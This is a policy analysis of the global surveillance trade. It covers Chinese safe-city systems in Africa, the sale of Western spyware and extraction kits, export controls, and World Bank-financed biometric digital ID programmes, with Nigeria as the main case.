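Political control is harder to detect as a motive at the time of purchase, because the same equipment is used to fight crime. Kampala's police bought face recognition from Huawei in 2019, citing crime. Ugandan opposition leaders say the authorities use such systems against opponents of President Yoweri Museveni. Wairagala Wakabi, a co-editor of the study of 11 African countries, makes a similar but broader charge in CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026).

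A government's stated reason is weak evidence of which purpose mattered most. Suppose governments interested only in crime cite crime 19 times out of 20, and governments that also hope to watch their opponents cite it 18 times out of 20. Citing crime then raises the odds that crime is a government's sole interest by only about 6 per cent. In Kenya the stated reason was even less informative, because the law required the ministry to plead urgency to avoid competitive bidding, whatever its real motive.

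Later misuse is also imperfect evidence of the original motive, since a new police chief or president may misuse equipment that a predecessor bought in good faith. Decisions that require the government to give something up are better evidence. A ministry that mainly wants to reduce robbery should put cameras where robberies happen, pay for enough officers to respond, and accept rules on who may search the recordings. One that mainly wants to watch its opponents has less reason to do any of these things.

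### Why American warnings fall flat

The United States has urged other governments not to buy Chinese technology, warning that the technology will weaken democracy and that China will use it to gain technological dominance. Jili agrees that surveillance systems can create security holes, deepen dependence on a supplier and make intrusive monitoring seem normal, but he thinks the warnings fail for two reasons.

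One problem with warnings about Beijing's strategy is that they misread why governments buy these systems. A minister who needs to respond to a terrorist attack wants an affordable system that works soon, and a warning doesn't provide one. Jili says most governments don't want to align strictly with either Washington or Beijing, and prefer to pick technology from several sources.

The other is that the warnings look selective. Western firms and security agencies have long taken part in the surveillance trade, and Jili also points to Pegasus, the phone spyware made by Israel's NSO Group. Governments that know this can easily conclude that Washington objects to China rather than to surveillance.

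Kenya's inquiry illustrates the first point. The MPs worried about foreign spying, but their concern was Safaricom's foreign owners. They knew Huawei would supply the equipment, yet their findings and recommendations don't mention the company. A warning about Huawei would have competed with more immediate concerns about terrorism, cost and procurement law.

Jili accepts that some selective warnings are true, but his argument suggests that the two American concerns need different remedies. Persuading a government to buy elsewhere would reduce the danger of Chinese access to data, but it may do little to stop that government from spying on its own citizens, because the demand for surveillance remains. Greitens recommends adapting the message to each country and to the officials who make the decision. In his paper for DFRLab, Jili goes further and says that American policy should help African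 governments with the problems that lead them to buy.

### Separating push from pull

The main objection to the demand-side view is that sellers help create the demand. Huawei held a Safe City summit in Africa in 2016 and advertised a much larger fall in crime in Kenya than police figures showed. In 2018 South African parliamentarians toured Shanghai's police offices to learn about digital policing, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*. Cheap credit can lead a buyer with only a vague interest to place an order. In Mauritius, Huawei made its bid before anyone had asked for one.

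Those who stress demand reply that suppliers still need buyers with a problem to solve, and that buyers don't simply take what China offers. Jili (2022), in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)*, notes that Kenya also uses face recognition from the Japanese company NEC at Mombasa's airport, installed with support from a Japanese-funded project. But he accepts that China's promotion of its products influences what happens.

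Kenya's history partly supports this view, because the government was trying to replace its police radios before any Chinese offer appears in the parliamentary account. But the 2002 tender was for a radio network. By 2012 the plan included cameras, the money was to come from China, and only Chinese firms could bid. By then terrorism had also become a greater threat, after Kenya's military intervention in Somalia. The need for better policing was Kenya's own, but Chinese sellers may have influenced what officials thought would meet it.

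Better evidence would come from cases in which one influence changes and the other doesn't. If Chinese banks cut their lending to a group of countries while crime there stays the same, a sharp fall in orders would suggest that credit was driving them. If the governments bought similar systems from other suppliers, demand would look more important. Researchers could test the effect of study tours by comparing cities whose officials have gone on one with similar cities whose officials are still waiting for a place. The order of events can also rule out a cause. Botswana signed its police cooperation agreement with China after buying Huawei's system, so the agreement can't have prompted the purchase.

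The most direct evidence would be a ministry's dated early drafts, compared with the record of its first meetings with vendors. The idea was probably the officials' own if they specified cameras and a command centre before Huawei or ZTE visited, and probably the seller's if the specification appeared afterwards and matched a company's brochure. Even these papers might not settle a case like Konza, where Huawei and the ministry made the proposal together.

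## The view that the trade is global and Western firms are part of it

While Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya, his security agents reportedly spied on journalists with technology from a French company, Amesys. In 2017 the Chinese company Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of face recognition, but the city doesn't use all their features because French law bans real-time face recognition. In these two cases, both described in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022), the supplier's country was a poor guide to which system was more worrying.

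The two cases illustrate the argument that a seller's nationality explains less than many accounts of Chinese exports suggest. American, Israeli and European companies sell to the same kinds of government as Chinese companies do, and often to the same ones. On this view, the buyer's laws and intentions matter more than where the equipment comes from, and a policy aimed only at China would miss much of the trade. "Western" includes Israel here because Israeli companies dominate sales of phone spyware.

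### What Western companies sell

| Product | Some of the sellers | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Phone spyware | NSO Group, Candiru and Paragon (Israel) | Remote access to a chosen person's phone |
| Phone extraction kits | Cellebrite (Israel), MSAB (Sweden) | A copy of the data on a phone that police have seized |
| Interception and filtering equipment | Trovicor (Germany), Sandvine (Canada) | Access to traffic on a whole network, and sometimes control over it |
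| Biometric matching | Clearview AI (United States), Oosto (Israel) | A person's identity, from a face or fingerprint |
| Data-integration software | Palantir (United States) | One search across many separate records |

Spyware gives an operator almost complete access to a phone, including its messages, files and microphone. Encryption doesn't help the owner, because the software reads messages on the phone. An agency can use it to follow an exile without sending anyone abroad. The companies that sell spyware also provide training, upgrades and technical support (Feldstein and Kot, 2023, *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*), so a police force can use it without employing hackers.

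Extraction kits work only on a phone that officers already have, so they are better suited to arrests than to pursuing exiles. They can sometimes recover deleted files. Feldstein and Kot report that Cellebrite has sold its kits to at least 23 governments, including those of Bahrain, China, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. More than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought extraction technology, and some use it in shoplifting and graffiti cases.

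Interception equipment collects calls, texts or internet traffic from a network, so it can cover far more people. According to Peterson and Hoffman, Bahraini authorities probably used Trovicor's technology to read the emails and texts of political activists. Interception equipment also includes deep packet inspection systems, such as the one Sandvine sold to Pakistan before leaving that market.

One-to-one biometric matching checks that a traveller is the person in the passport. Police need one-to-many matching to identify people in a crowd, because it searches a database to find an unknown person's name from their face. Oosto exports recognition technology and supplies surveillance equipment for checkpoints in the West Bank.

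Data-integration software lets an officer search many sources at once and connect a phone number, a car and an address to one person, but it doesn't collect data itself. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) describes a specialised version, the monitoring centre, which police and intelligence agencies use to store and analyse communications from several surveillance systems.

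### Who pays and who is in control

Governments generally buy spyware directly from the vendor, and Feldstein and Kot describe no financing like China Eximbank's twenty-year loans. Estonia made a $30 million down payment on NSO's Pegasus. But foreign governments sometimes pay. The US Central Intelligence Agency bought Pegasus for Djibouti, and an EU trust fund for Africa financed mobile interception technology for Niger, although the European Commission had not assessed the risks.

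The buyer's officers choose the targets, but the company keeps the software working, which gives it some power over its customers. Paragon says its spyware becomes ineffective in about 12 hours without essential updates. But Sandvik (2026) notes in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* that Paragon has no technical way to know whether customers misuse the product. It may therefore not learn when it ought to stop the updates. A phone-extraction kit is harder to take back. Russian authorities used Cellebrite's technology on an activist's phone after the company had cancelled its dealings in Russia.

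The seller's government may also impose conditions. Israeli companies need an export licence from the defence ministry, and foreign policy affects the ministry's decisions. Israel blocked Ukraine from buying Pegasus and stopped Estonia from using it against Russian targets, reportedly because it feared a confrontation with Russia. Feldstein and Kot conclude that the ministry gives little weight to buyers' human rights records. Israel's strategic interests, like China's, therefore help to decide who gets surveillance technology.

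### Who buys spyware

Feldstein and Kot compiled the best public inventory of buyers. It covers spyware and extraction kits, but not interception or filtering, and draws on public evidence from 2011 to 2023. They found that at least 74 governments had contracted with commercial suppliers. The 2020 version listed 65, but the two versions cover slightly different products.

The 74 countries consist of 31 electoral autocracies, 13 closed autocracies, 16 electoral democracies and 14 liberal democracies. At the time, V-Dem classed about half the world's countries as democracies, so the inventory includes roughly half of all autocracies and a third of all democracies. The real gap could be smaller, because researchers often discover spyware by examining the phones of journalists and activists and are therefore less likely to notice a government that uses it only against drug traffickers. But closed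 states are better at hiding their contracts, which could make the real gap larger.

The strength of the evidence also varies by country. Bulgaria is in the inventory because researchers found a spyware server registered to one of its ministries, and Madagascar because "likely" government-backed actors bought a product. The evidence for Spain and Greece includes named victims. The total therefore mixes governments that probably acquired a tool with governments that demonstrably used one. The total also depends on which companies have attracted attention. Hacking Team, an Italian firm, appears often partly because a leak in 2015 exposed its invoices.

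Israel is the leading source, since 56 of the 74 governments bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) identified 188 makers of spyware and other tools for covert surveillance of communications, in 31 states, but only 13 per cent of them were in the Middle East and 51 per cent were in Europe. The figures are compatible, because a few Israeli companies can have many customers, and the European total includes makers of interception equipment.

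Chinese and Western companies share customers in the inventory. Of the 11 African governments that the Institute of Development Studies found using Chinese camera systems, six are also listed as buyers of Western spyware or extraction kits: Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. All four of Geedge's named customers are listed as buyers of such Western products too, and China itself is listed as a user of Cellebrite's kits. This overlap is good evidence that many governments buy what they need from whoever sells it. It also suggests that Chinese and Western products are often complements, since a camera network and a spyware licence do different jobs.

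British intelligence has published higher totals. In 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre said that more than 80 countries had bought commercial hacking tools over the previous decade. It based this partly on classified intelligence, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. In April 2026 it raised the figure to about 100, SOFX reported in *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). Because some of the evidence is secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase comes from new buyers and how much from better intelligence about existing ones.

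Nobody has a reliable figure for how much the trade is worth. Feldstein and Kot cite an estimate of over $12 billion in global sales, but the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, could not find a rigorous source for it.

### American parts in Chinese systems

Surveillance systems from Chinese companies may contain a good deal of American technology. Haver writes in *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* that Chinese surveillance companies rely on hard drives from Seagate and Western Digital and on processors from Intel and Nvidia. Seagate reportedly worked with Hikvision to develop the first hard drive made for surveillance. A foreign city that buys Hikvision cameras may therefore store its recordings on American disks.

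Chinese police forces also buy American products themselves. A Chinese dealer claims in a brochure that more than 80 police bodies use software from Cognitech, a Californian company, to clarify blurred video. The dealer has reason to exaggerate, but official procurement records also show many purchases from 2010 to 2021. Haver found that police in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 481 Seagate and Western Digital drives in the first part of 2022. In their purchasing documents, Chinese police sometimes explain that the American product performs better than any domestic one. In other cases they probably want to match equipment their partner organisations already have.

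American companies have reached these customers through police trade fairs, distributors and subsidiaries in China. Much of the trade has been legal. In 2019 and 2020, the United States put 21 Chinese police bodies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. But Haver judges that many of the products were probably not covered by American export controls.

Seagate's role is not equivalent to Huawei's, because a hard drive stores whatever its owner records and comes with no loan, command centre or police training. But the evidence does show that Chinese suppliers depended on American hardware, at least until 2022, which gave Washington a possible means of pressure. Peterson and Hoffman caution that supply chains are too opaque to tell how well American restrictions have worked.

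Buyers themselves also mix suppliers from different countries. Bromley and Brockmann cite a 2025 Amnesty International investigation that traced Pakistan's surveillance and censorship system to Chinese, European, Emirati and North American companies.

### The rules on exports in 2026

The basic international export rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree lists of military and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military or security uses). Each member applies the lists through its own laws. The members include Russia and the United States but not China or Israel, although Israel uses the dual-use list. Since 2012 members have added five categories of surveillance technology, none of which covers face recognition. They include mobile phone interception equipment, tools for delivering and controlling spyware, extraction kits and monitoring centres.

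A company needs a licence to export a listed item, but the government may still grant one. Wassenaar recommends that members consider human rights when they license conventional weapons, but makes no such recommendation for dual-use goods.

The EU's stricter dual-use regulation makes the list binding in every member state. Governments must also refuse a licence for sales to a foreign army or security service where there is a clear risk of internal repression. Article 5 also lets them control unlisted tools for covert surveillance, but Bromley and Brockmann found no reports that any member state had ever used it, and suggest that its narrow wording may be the reason. Britain widened its controls on unlisted goods in 2022 and has used them to cover surveillance exports.

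How governments apply export rules matters at least as much as the rules' content. EU states approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology between 2015 and 2017 and rejected only 14. In 2019 they granted 44 licences for listed items and refused 81, which Feldstein and Kot take as a sign of tighter practice. But companies can export from a country with a more lenient government. Israel did not allow exports of sensitive technology to Bangladesh, so the Israeli businessman Tal Dilian set up a subsidiary in Cyprus that sold interception equipment to Bangladesh's monitoring agency. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* that brokers and resellers have also enabled sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented.

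Online services create another gap. When a customer uses surveillance software on a company's server without downloading it, states disagree about whether an export has taken place and who the exporter is.

The United States has gone further and penalised particular companies. In November 2021 it put NSO and Candiru on the Entity List with a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The listing restricts what NSO can obtain from the United States, because American officials will normally refuse a supplier's application for a licence, but it doesn't forbid NSO to sell spyware. In March 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on members of Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware, according to the Atlantic Council's *Markets Matter* (2024).

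The newest rules are voluntary. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools, and it produced a code of practice for states in April 2025. By March 2026, 27 states had endorsed the code, including the United States, Italy and Greece, but not Israel or Cyprus. Guidelines for companies followed in November 2026, with American support. They recommend that companies comply with export controls, assess risks and monitor who can use their products. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that campaigners had wanted more, including a compulsory "kill switch" for disabling a tool. There is also no clear way to track what each country does to keep its promises.

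### Do courts, investors and the press restrain Western sellers?

Those who distinguish between Chinese and Western suppliers can argue that Chinese firms usually sell safe city systems, which record everyone who passes a camera, while Western firms usually sell spyware, which targets selected people. Western firms also operate where people can sue them, investors can question them and journalists can publish what they find.

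The first difference is real for spyware and extraction kits, but not for the equipment that Amesys and Sandvine sold, which works on whole networks. Even where it holds, a government can weaken the press and the opposition by watching only a few hundred people. In 2021 a group of news organisations obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected. Analysts put names to more than 1,000 of them, including 189 journalists and over 600 politicians and officials. Well-known people are easier to identify, so they probably make up a smaller share of the full list.

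Courts and investigators have hurt some Western sellers. FinFisher, a German spyware company, shut down in 2022 after authorities raided it. In 2024 an American judge found NSO liable for hacking 1,400 WhatsApp users' devices. Chinese police seem very unlikely to raid Geedge for selling a firewall to Myanmar. But these actions against Western sellers had much less effect on the overall supply of spyware. Feldstein and Kot found that as FinFisher and Hacking Team declined, governments moved to NSO, Candiru and Cytrox, the developer of Predator.

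Investors have been a weaker restraint. Even after Washington blacklisted NSO, the number of American investors in spyware companies rose from 11 in 2023 to 31 in 2024, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*.

Paragon is a good test because it has an American owner and faced a public scandal in 2025 over allegations that Italy had misused its spyware. The research group Citizen Lab confirmed that someone had used the spyware to target two journalists and two activists. Paragon cancelled its contracts with Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence services, but Sandvik writes that it did so rather than investigate the allegations. Press coverage therefore led to both agencies losing their supplier, but the company did not give a full account of what the agencies had done.

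The scandal doesn't seem to have harmed the business much. The combined revenue of Paragon and REDLattice, the American company it merged with, rose 29 per cent to $267 million in the year to June 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* that they now plan to list on the Nasdaq. Published accounts should make the company more transparent, but they are unlikely to disclose whose phones its customers have hacked.

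Serbia is a harder case for those who trust Western checks on the trade. In October 2026, weeks before parliamentary elections, researchers reported finding Pegasus on the devices of prominent critics of the government. The confirmed and suspected targets included a university rector who supported the country's protests and a prosecutor who had investigated a property development (Otto 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*). Traces on a phone are better evidence of which spyware was used than of who used it. But if the government was responsible, it had replaced its earlier suppliers. The 2023 inventory lists Serbia as a customer of FinFisher, which has since closed, and of Cytrox, whose parent group came under American sanctions.

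## Digital identity paid for by development banks: the case for and against

Nigeria signed its $470 million contract with ZTE for a police network in 2010. Ten years later the World Bank approved a $430 million programme to give Nigerians a digital ID. Unlike ZTE, the programme's lenders had no equipment to sell, and they attached conditions on privacy and discrimination. But development banks still influence what a government acquires, because they bring money, advice and a preferred design that their critics think is itself harmful.

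### How a biometric ID works

A digital ID begins with enrolment. An agent records a person's name, date of birth and a few other details, photographs their face, and scans their fingerprints and sometimes their irises. Many countries also ask for a document such as a birth certificate, which is a problem where large numbers of people have none.

Software then compares the new fingerprints and face with those of everyone already on the register, to stop anyone enrolling twice. This is one-to-many matching, as in police face recognition. If the software finds a likely match, staff have to decide whether it is the same person. If it finds none, the system issues a number. Nigeria's numbers are random, so they don't reveal a person's sex or year of birth, according to the World Bank's *Nigeria Digital Identification for Development Project* (2020).

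Authentication happens later, each time the holder needs to prove who they are. At a bank or welfare office, the holder gives the number and puts a finger on a scanner, and the system compares the print with the single record under that number. It needs to return only a yes or a no. Fingerprints aren't essential at this stage. Moroccan officials say in Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026) that Morocco sends people a one-time password instead.

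Both kinds of matching make mistakes, and a small error rate can affect many people. If a country checked 30 million genuine welfare claimants once a month and 1 per cent failed, there would be 300,000 failures a month. If the failures were random, each person would have an 11 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of failing at least once in a year. About 3.4 million people would fail at some point, but most could collect their money the next month. If worn fingerprints caused the failures, the same 300,000 people might fail every month and get nothing all year. The error rate is 1 per cent in both cases, so to judge the harm we also need to know who fails and whether the office has another way to check them.

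Errors in the search for duplicates grow faster than the population. Registering N people takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, because the software compares each newcomer with everyone already registered. Nigeria's current target of 180 million people would require about 16 quadrillion comparisons. If the software wrongly reported a match once in every trillion comparisons (again an invented rate), it would produce about 16,000 false matches. A country with twice as many people would get about four times as many false matches.

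### How India's system became a model

Much of this design comes from Aadhaar, the national ID that India launched in 2009. It has enrolled over 1.3 billion people, according to Biometric Update's *New Digital Public Infrastructure program from World Bank aims for inclusivity*. Aadhaar showed that a poor country could register almost everyone within a few years. But its engineers built it for India, so other governments couldn't simply install a copy.

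The World Bank did much to spread the idea abroad. In 2014 it launched Identification for Development (ID4D), an initiative that advises governments and supports the Bank's loans for ID systems. In 2017 the Bank and the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, coordinated work on ten Principles on Identification for Sustainable Development, which call for systems that include everyone, protect personal data and use open technical standards. The World Bank's *Inclusive and Trusted Digital ID Can Unlock Opportunities* (2019) reports that the Bank helped Moroccan officials learn about Aadhaar from India. India also promotes its approach directly. Its government's press bureau, PIB, reports cooperation agreements with 24 countries on digital public infrastructure, which covers ID, payments and data exchange.

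In 2018, specialists linked to the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore wrote the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), which any government can download free of charge and change. Nandan Nilekani, who had led Aadhaar, supported the work. The Gates Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Tata Trusts were among the first funders. The first two are also partners of the World Bank in its work on ID, so the groups that promote the model, pay for the software and arrange the loans partly overlap.

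A country usually starts with a free pilot. For three or four months, MOSIP's staff and partner companies help it register two or three thousand people on sample equipment. The government has no obligation to continue, but Biometric Update reports that most governments have. The pilot also gives the government a rough budget to take to the World Bank or another lender.

When a free trial is followed by a loan, the providers seem to be driving adoption. Sierra Leone's technology minister has said of such shared digital systems that "there's a feeling of this thing being done to us and not with us". In Ethiopia, the demand seems to have come more from within the country. Its engineers heard about MOSIP in a webinar, downloaded the code and had a test version running before the government signed any agreement.

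The World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) says it has helped 80 countries since 2015, but this help includes advice as well as loans, and the Bank gives no total for ID lending. In 2019 the Bank put its finance for ID and civil registration at more than $1 billion across over 45 countries. Some later projects are large, such as a $350 million project in Ethiopia.

MOSIP claimed 29 partner countries and 161 million registered people at the end of 2025. But MOSIP (2025) lists national rollouts in only 14 of them and pilots in the other 15. The 14 include Nigeria, which was still moving its records to a MOSIP-based system, and Morocco, which uses the software to register people for social programmes and keeps a separate national ID card. Biometric Update reports that MOSIP's count had risen to 185 million digital identities by May 2026.

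### Nigeria's loan and its conditions

Nigeria is borrowing $115 million for its digital identity programme from the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for poorer countries, $215 million from the European Investment Bank and $100 million from the French Development Agency. A government agency, the National Identity Management Commission, runs the register. By late 2024 it had licensed about 134 partners, including mobile phone companies, to enrol people. The French company IDEMIA and NADRA, Pakistan's ID authority, supply the matching software and the software that connects it to the rest of the system, according to Nairametrics' *World Bank says Nigeria on track with 70 of NIN target achieved* (2024).

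The project copies India's method of paying for enrolment. Partners earn a fee only after the system has searched for duplicates, found none and issued a number, so they gain nothing by registering someone twice. Independent experts verify the totals every six months. Nigeria has to meet several legal and technical conditions before the lenders release this money.

| Money | What must happen first | Progress |
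|---|---|---|
| World Bank credit takes effect | French loan is ready and a steering committee is in place | December 2021 |
| European Investment Bank loan takes effect | A data protection law is in force, with an independent authority to enforce it | Law passed in June 2023 |
| First half of the World Bank's enrolment fees | A data protection law passes and the Bank approves the enrolment system | June 2023 and March 2024 |
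| Second half of those fees | Nigeria changes its ID law on eligibility, compulsory use and data sharing | New Act signed in June 2026 |

The French agency follows the World Bank's conditions. The loan agreement also binds Nigeria in practice to some of the Principles' aims, because the project manual has to cover them, along with four "Pillars of Inclusion". One pillar forbids the commission to refuse people a number because they have no documents, and another protects people who cannot give fingerprints.

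The conditions had some effect. Nigeria's president had declined to sign a data protection bill in 2019, and the lenders withheld the enrolment fees until a law was in place. The World Bank's *Restructuring Paper* attributes 22 months of delay partly to this requirement. But Nigeria kept enrolling people in the meantime. The project supported 74 million enrolments with infrastructure and procedures before both early conditions were met, and later paid fees for about 22 million of them. Many Nigerians must therefore have given the state their fingerprints before it had a data protection law. The project did cut the enrolment form from 86 fields to 10.

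In late 2024 the World Bank extended the project to 31 December 2026 and raised its target from 148 million people to 180 million. It continued partly because, if it left, the French agency would cancel its loan and the European Investment Bank might have to redesign its loan. Lenders that depend on one another in this way will find it harder to threaten to leave.

Macdonald (2026) reports in *Nigerian president calls for 95% digital ID coverage by year-end* that Nigeria had enrolled 142 million people by September 2026. MOSIP's figure for the end of 2025 was just over 124 million, which suggests about two million new enrolments a month. At that rate, Nigeria will finish the year close to the original target and about 30 million short of the new one.

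The last condition took longest. President Bola Tinubu signed a new identity law on 26 June 2026, 16 months later than the World Bank had expected. A Bank representative attended the ceremony, according to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership (2026), but that doesn't show that the Bank accepts the law as meeting its condition.

### The World Bank's case

The Bank begins its case with people who can't prove who they are. Its 2019 article describes Mariam, a Ugandan trader who couldn't use the official border crossing into Kenya because she had no ID, and had to take long, dangerous routes instead. Other people without papers may be unable to enrol in school, get a phone or claim a benefit.

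More than a billion people lacked official proof of identity in 2017, about 850 million in 2021 and about 800 million in the latest estimate, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. The decline is consistent with the Bank's claims, but it doesn't show that digital systems caused it. Many of those still without proof are children whose births were never registered, and they need a birth certificate more than a fingerprint scan. The Nigerian project therefore includes $40 million, largely for digital birth registration that also gives each baby an ID number.

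The Bank also expects digital ID to reduce leakage, meaning benefit money that never reaches the people it is for. A search for duplicates can find people who have registered twice, and a biometric check makes it harder to collect money for someone who doesn't exist. In Mexico, a MOSIP pilot found and cancelled duplicate IDs in the national population register. But neither check prevents an official from underpaying a real claimant. Payment straight into a bank account can help with that, which is why the Bank promotes digital ID and digital payments together. Its example is Shanti, an Indian woman whose relative sometimes took part of the cash the postman delivered. Her money now goes into an account she opened with her Aadhaar number and fingerprint.

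The third argument in favour is that digital identity can widen access to banking. When the Bank designed its project, more than 60 per cent of Nigerians aged 15 or over had no bank or mobile money account, and among women the figure was 72 per cent. Banks must check who their customers are, and paper checks can cost more than a small account is worth. According to a World Economic Forum article cited by Biometric Update, Aadhaar cut the cost of verifying someone from between $10 and $20 to $0.27. The article argues for India's model, but even a much smaller saving would make poor customers more attractive to banks.

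The Bank's most impressive results come from the Philippines, where 80 million people have enrolled. It reports 8 million new bank accounts and says that benefit processing now takes one day instead of four. These would be substantial gains for people who queue for small payments. But the Bank gives no comparison group, and the government may have changed its forms, staffing or banking rules at the same time. Comparing provinces that got the ID early with similar ones that got it later would give better evidence. It would also help to know how many people gave up because they couldn't complete the new process, since leaving them out could make the average processing time look shorter.

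### A number without a legal status

The best-known critique is *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?* (2022), from New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ). The paper accepts that the Bank means well, but argues that the model the Bank promotes, based heavily on Aadhaar, is linked to large-scale human rights violations, and that nobody has convincingly proved its promised benefits.

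One of their objections is that the ID provides a "transactional" identity. It lets a bank confirm that today's customer is the person who opened the account, but it doesn't settle whether that person is a citizen or what the state owes them. Nigeria's project fits this description closely, because everyone in the country can get a number regardless of citizenship or legal status. The Bank regards that as a strength, and for an undocumented migrant who wants a phone it probably is. But a stateless person who enrols remains stateless, and a government can point to high enrolment figures without having dealt with statelessness.

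Linking the number to citizenship has risks too. Uganda issues different IDs to citizens and foreigners, and added software to MOSIP that applies its constitutional rules on citizenship. Applicants who fail the automated check must satisfy an official who reads their documents. The link to citizenship gives the ID more legal meaning, but someone with poor papers may end up with no ID at all.

### Who is left out

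People can miss out on services because they never get an ID, or because the ID doesn't work when they need it. In both cases, the harm depends on whether they can get the service another way. Low enrolment does little harm if a clerk will accept a letter from the village chief, but a great deal if the law requires an ID number.

Nigeria had already reached the second situation by late 2024, when the World Bank wrote that almost half of Nigerians, mostly women, disabled people and other disadvantaged groups, had no digital ID. Nigeria still required one for cash transfers and bank accounts. The Bank concluded that the lack of an ID was shutting the most vulnerable people out of government help. Its remedy was to enrol more people, and the project bought 1,000 enrolment devices for the agency that runs the cash transfers, with another 3,000 to follow. Critics would say that the government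 should have accepted other proof of identity until everyone had been able to enrol.

This is strong evidence that the rule excluded people, but the figure of almost half is not an exclusion error. Many Nigerians without a number weren't entitled to a cash transfer, and some who were entitled may have enrolled in time to get it. To measure the error, researchers would need to start from a list of eligible households and find out which went unpaid because they lacked an ID.

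Rosemary Kisembo, the head of Uganda's registration authority, told Biometric Update that the public's biggest complaint is how long it takes to get an ID. She spoke of cutting the wait from 30 or 60 days to three or five. A pensioner who has enrolled but needs the card to collect money is in practice excluded until it arrives, although the official statistics would count that person as covered.

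Some people who have a digital ID don't use it. In developing countries with advanced systems, 40 per cent of adults report having one and 30 per cent report having used it, according to Women's World Banking's *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap*. The ten-point gap is at best a loose upper limit on the share of adults who tried to use their ID and failed, because some of those who hadn't used theirs may not have needed to.

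More than 70 organisations and individuals made similar complaints in an open letter, Access Now's *World Bank and its donors must protect human rights in digital ID*. The signatories include Privacy International, the Indian economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera, and two Ugandan groups. They asked for an independent, rights-based review of the Bank's role by autumn 2023, and wanted the Bank to stop requiring or financing new ID systems until then. They also asked for more openness about the Bank's advice and loans, regular meetings with senior staff, and money for research on local conditions before a system is built. They said the Bank should refuse to lend where the rule of law is too weak for safeguards to work.

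The letter also warns about surveillance. A national ID programme creates the database of named faces that police need for face recognition. Nigeria's project is designed to limit this danger by keeping biometric records separate from names and by sending service providers a yes or no instead of personal data. However, a later government with access to both databases could reverse these design choices.

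### What the Bank has changed

The Bank has not met the letter's central demand. It kept lending, and in Nigeria it raised the enrolment target after the critics had asked for a pause. It has responded mostly in its later guidance, where it accepts much of what the critics said was wrong but does not accept that the model is at fault.

In slides from 2025, the World Bank lists legal barriers, discrimination, cost and technology that fails "with no backup or redress" among the reasons people lose out. It also says that policies and service providers require ID too often, which is close to what the critics argue. The Bank had already warned in 2019 that manual labourers with worn fingerprints could be excluded if there was no alternative, so its position wasn't entirely a response to the letter.

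The Bank now also separates the stages of adoption more carefully. Eichholtzer, presenting its data at the International Telecommunication Union, distinguishes between owning a digital ID, using it and benefiting from it. This makes it harder to present enrolment alone as a success, although the Bank's summary for 2026 still puts enrolment first in its country results.

A 2026 World Bank procurement guide recommends an independent agent to check the technical work and a plan for the vendor to hand the system over, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank unveils DPI procurement guide for more integrated digital services* (2026). These measures should help governments avoid bad contracts, but they do little for a claimant whose fingerprint won't scan.

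Nigeria's new identity law suggests how hard it is for a lender to keep ID from becoming a barrier. The Bank's final condition covered, among other things, the rules on compulsory use. Yet the new law makes the number mandatory for more services, including passports, voter registration and bank accounts, according to the lawyers Agbakoba-Onyejianya and Adeboye (2026). It also requires agencies such as the immigration service to connect their databases to the national one, and EU SEE's *National Identity Management Commission Act aims to improve responsive governance* (2026), an alert for civil society groups, warns of risks to fundamental freedoms. If the population is still about 210 million, the Bank's 2024 estimate, roughly a third of Nigerians had no number that September.

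### Has open-source software reduced lock-in?

MOSIP's creators wanted to free governments from dependence on a single vendor, a problem that officials in several countries describe. Sierra Leone had to pay for licences every year. Kisembo says Uganda's old proprietary system was good but became very difficult to change once the supplier's contract had expired. The hardware was also failing, and staff couldn't find spare parts. They needed about three months to copy the records to a safe place before moving them to MOSIP.

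Control over the code has let these governments adapt the system. Ethiopia added its own calendar and language, and Uganda changed the rules on who gets which number. Uganda also expanded the record from MOSIP's standard 10 fields to as many as 150. Open code therefore frees a government from its vendor, but it also lets the government disregard the designers' view that an ID system should collect as little as possible. In Nigeria, a project with lenders' conditions, rather than the software, reduced the number of fields.

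However, Yodahe Zemichael, who runs Ethiopia's programme, says that open source is "free to license" but not "free to run". A country needs engineers to install, secure and update the software. Morocco can't add face recognition until it has moved to a newer version of MOSIP, and Ethiopia is still planning the same move. MOSIP depends largely on donors for its annual budget of $5 million to $7 million, and the Gates Foundation has signalled that it will scale back some related funding by 2030. If the money ran out, governments would still have the code, but they might have to pay someone else to maintain it.

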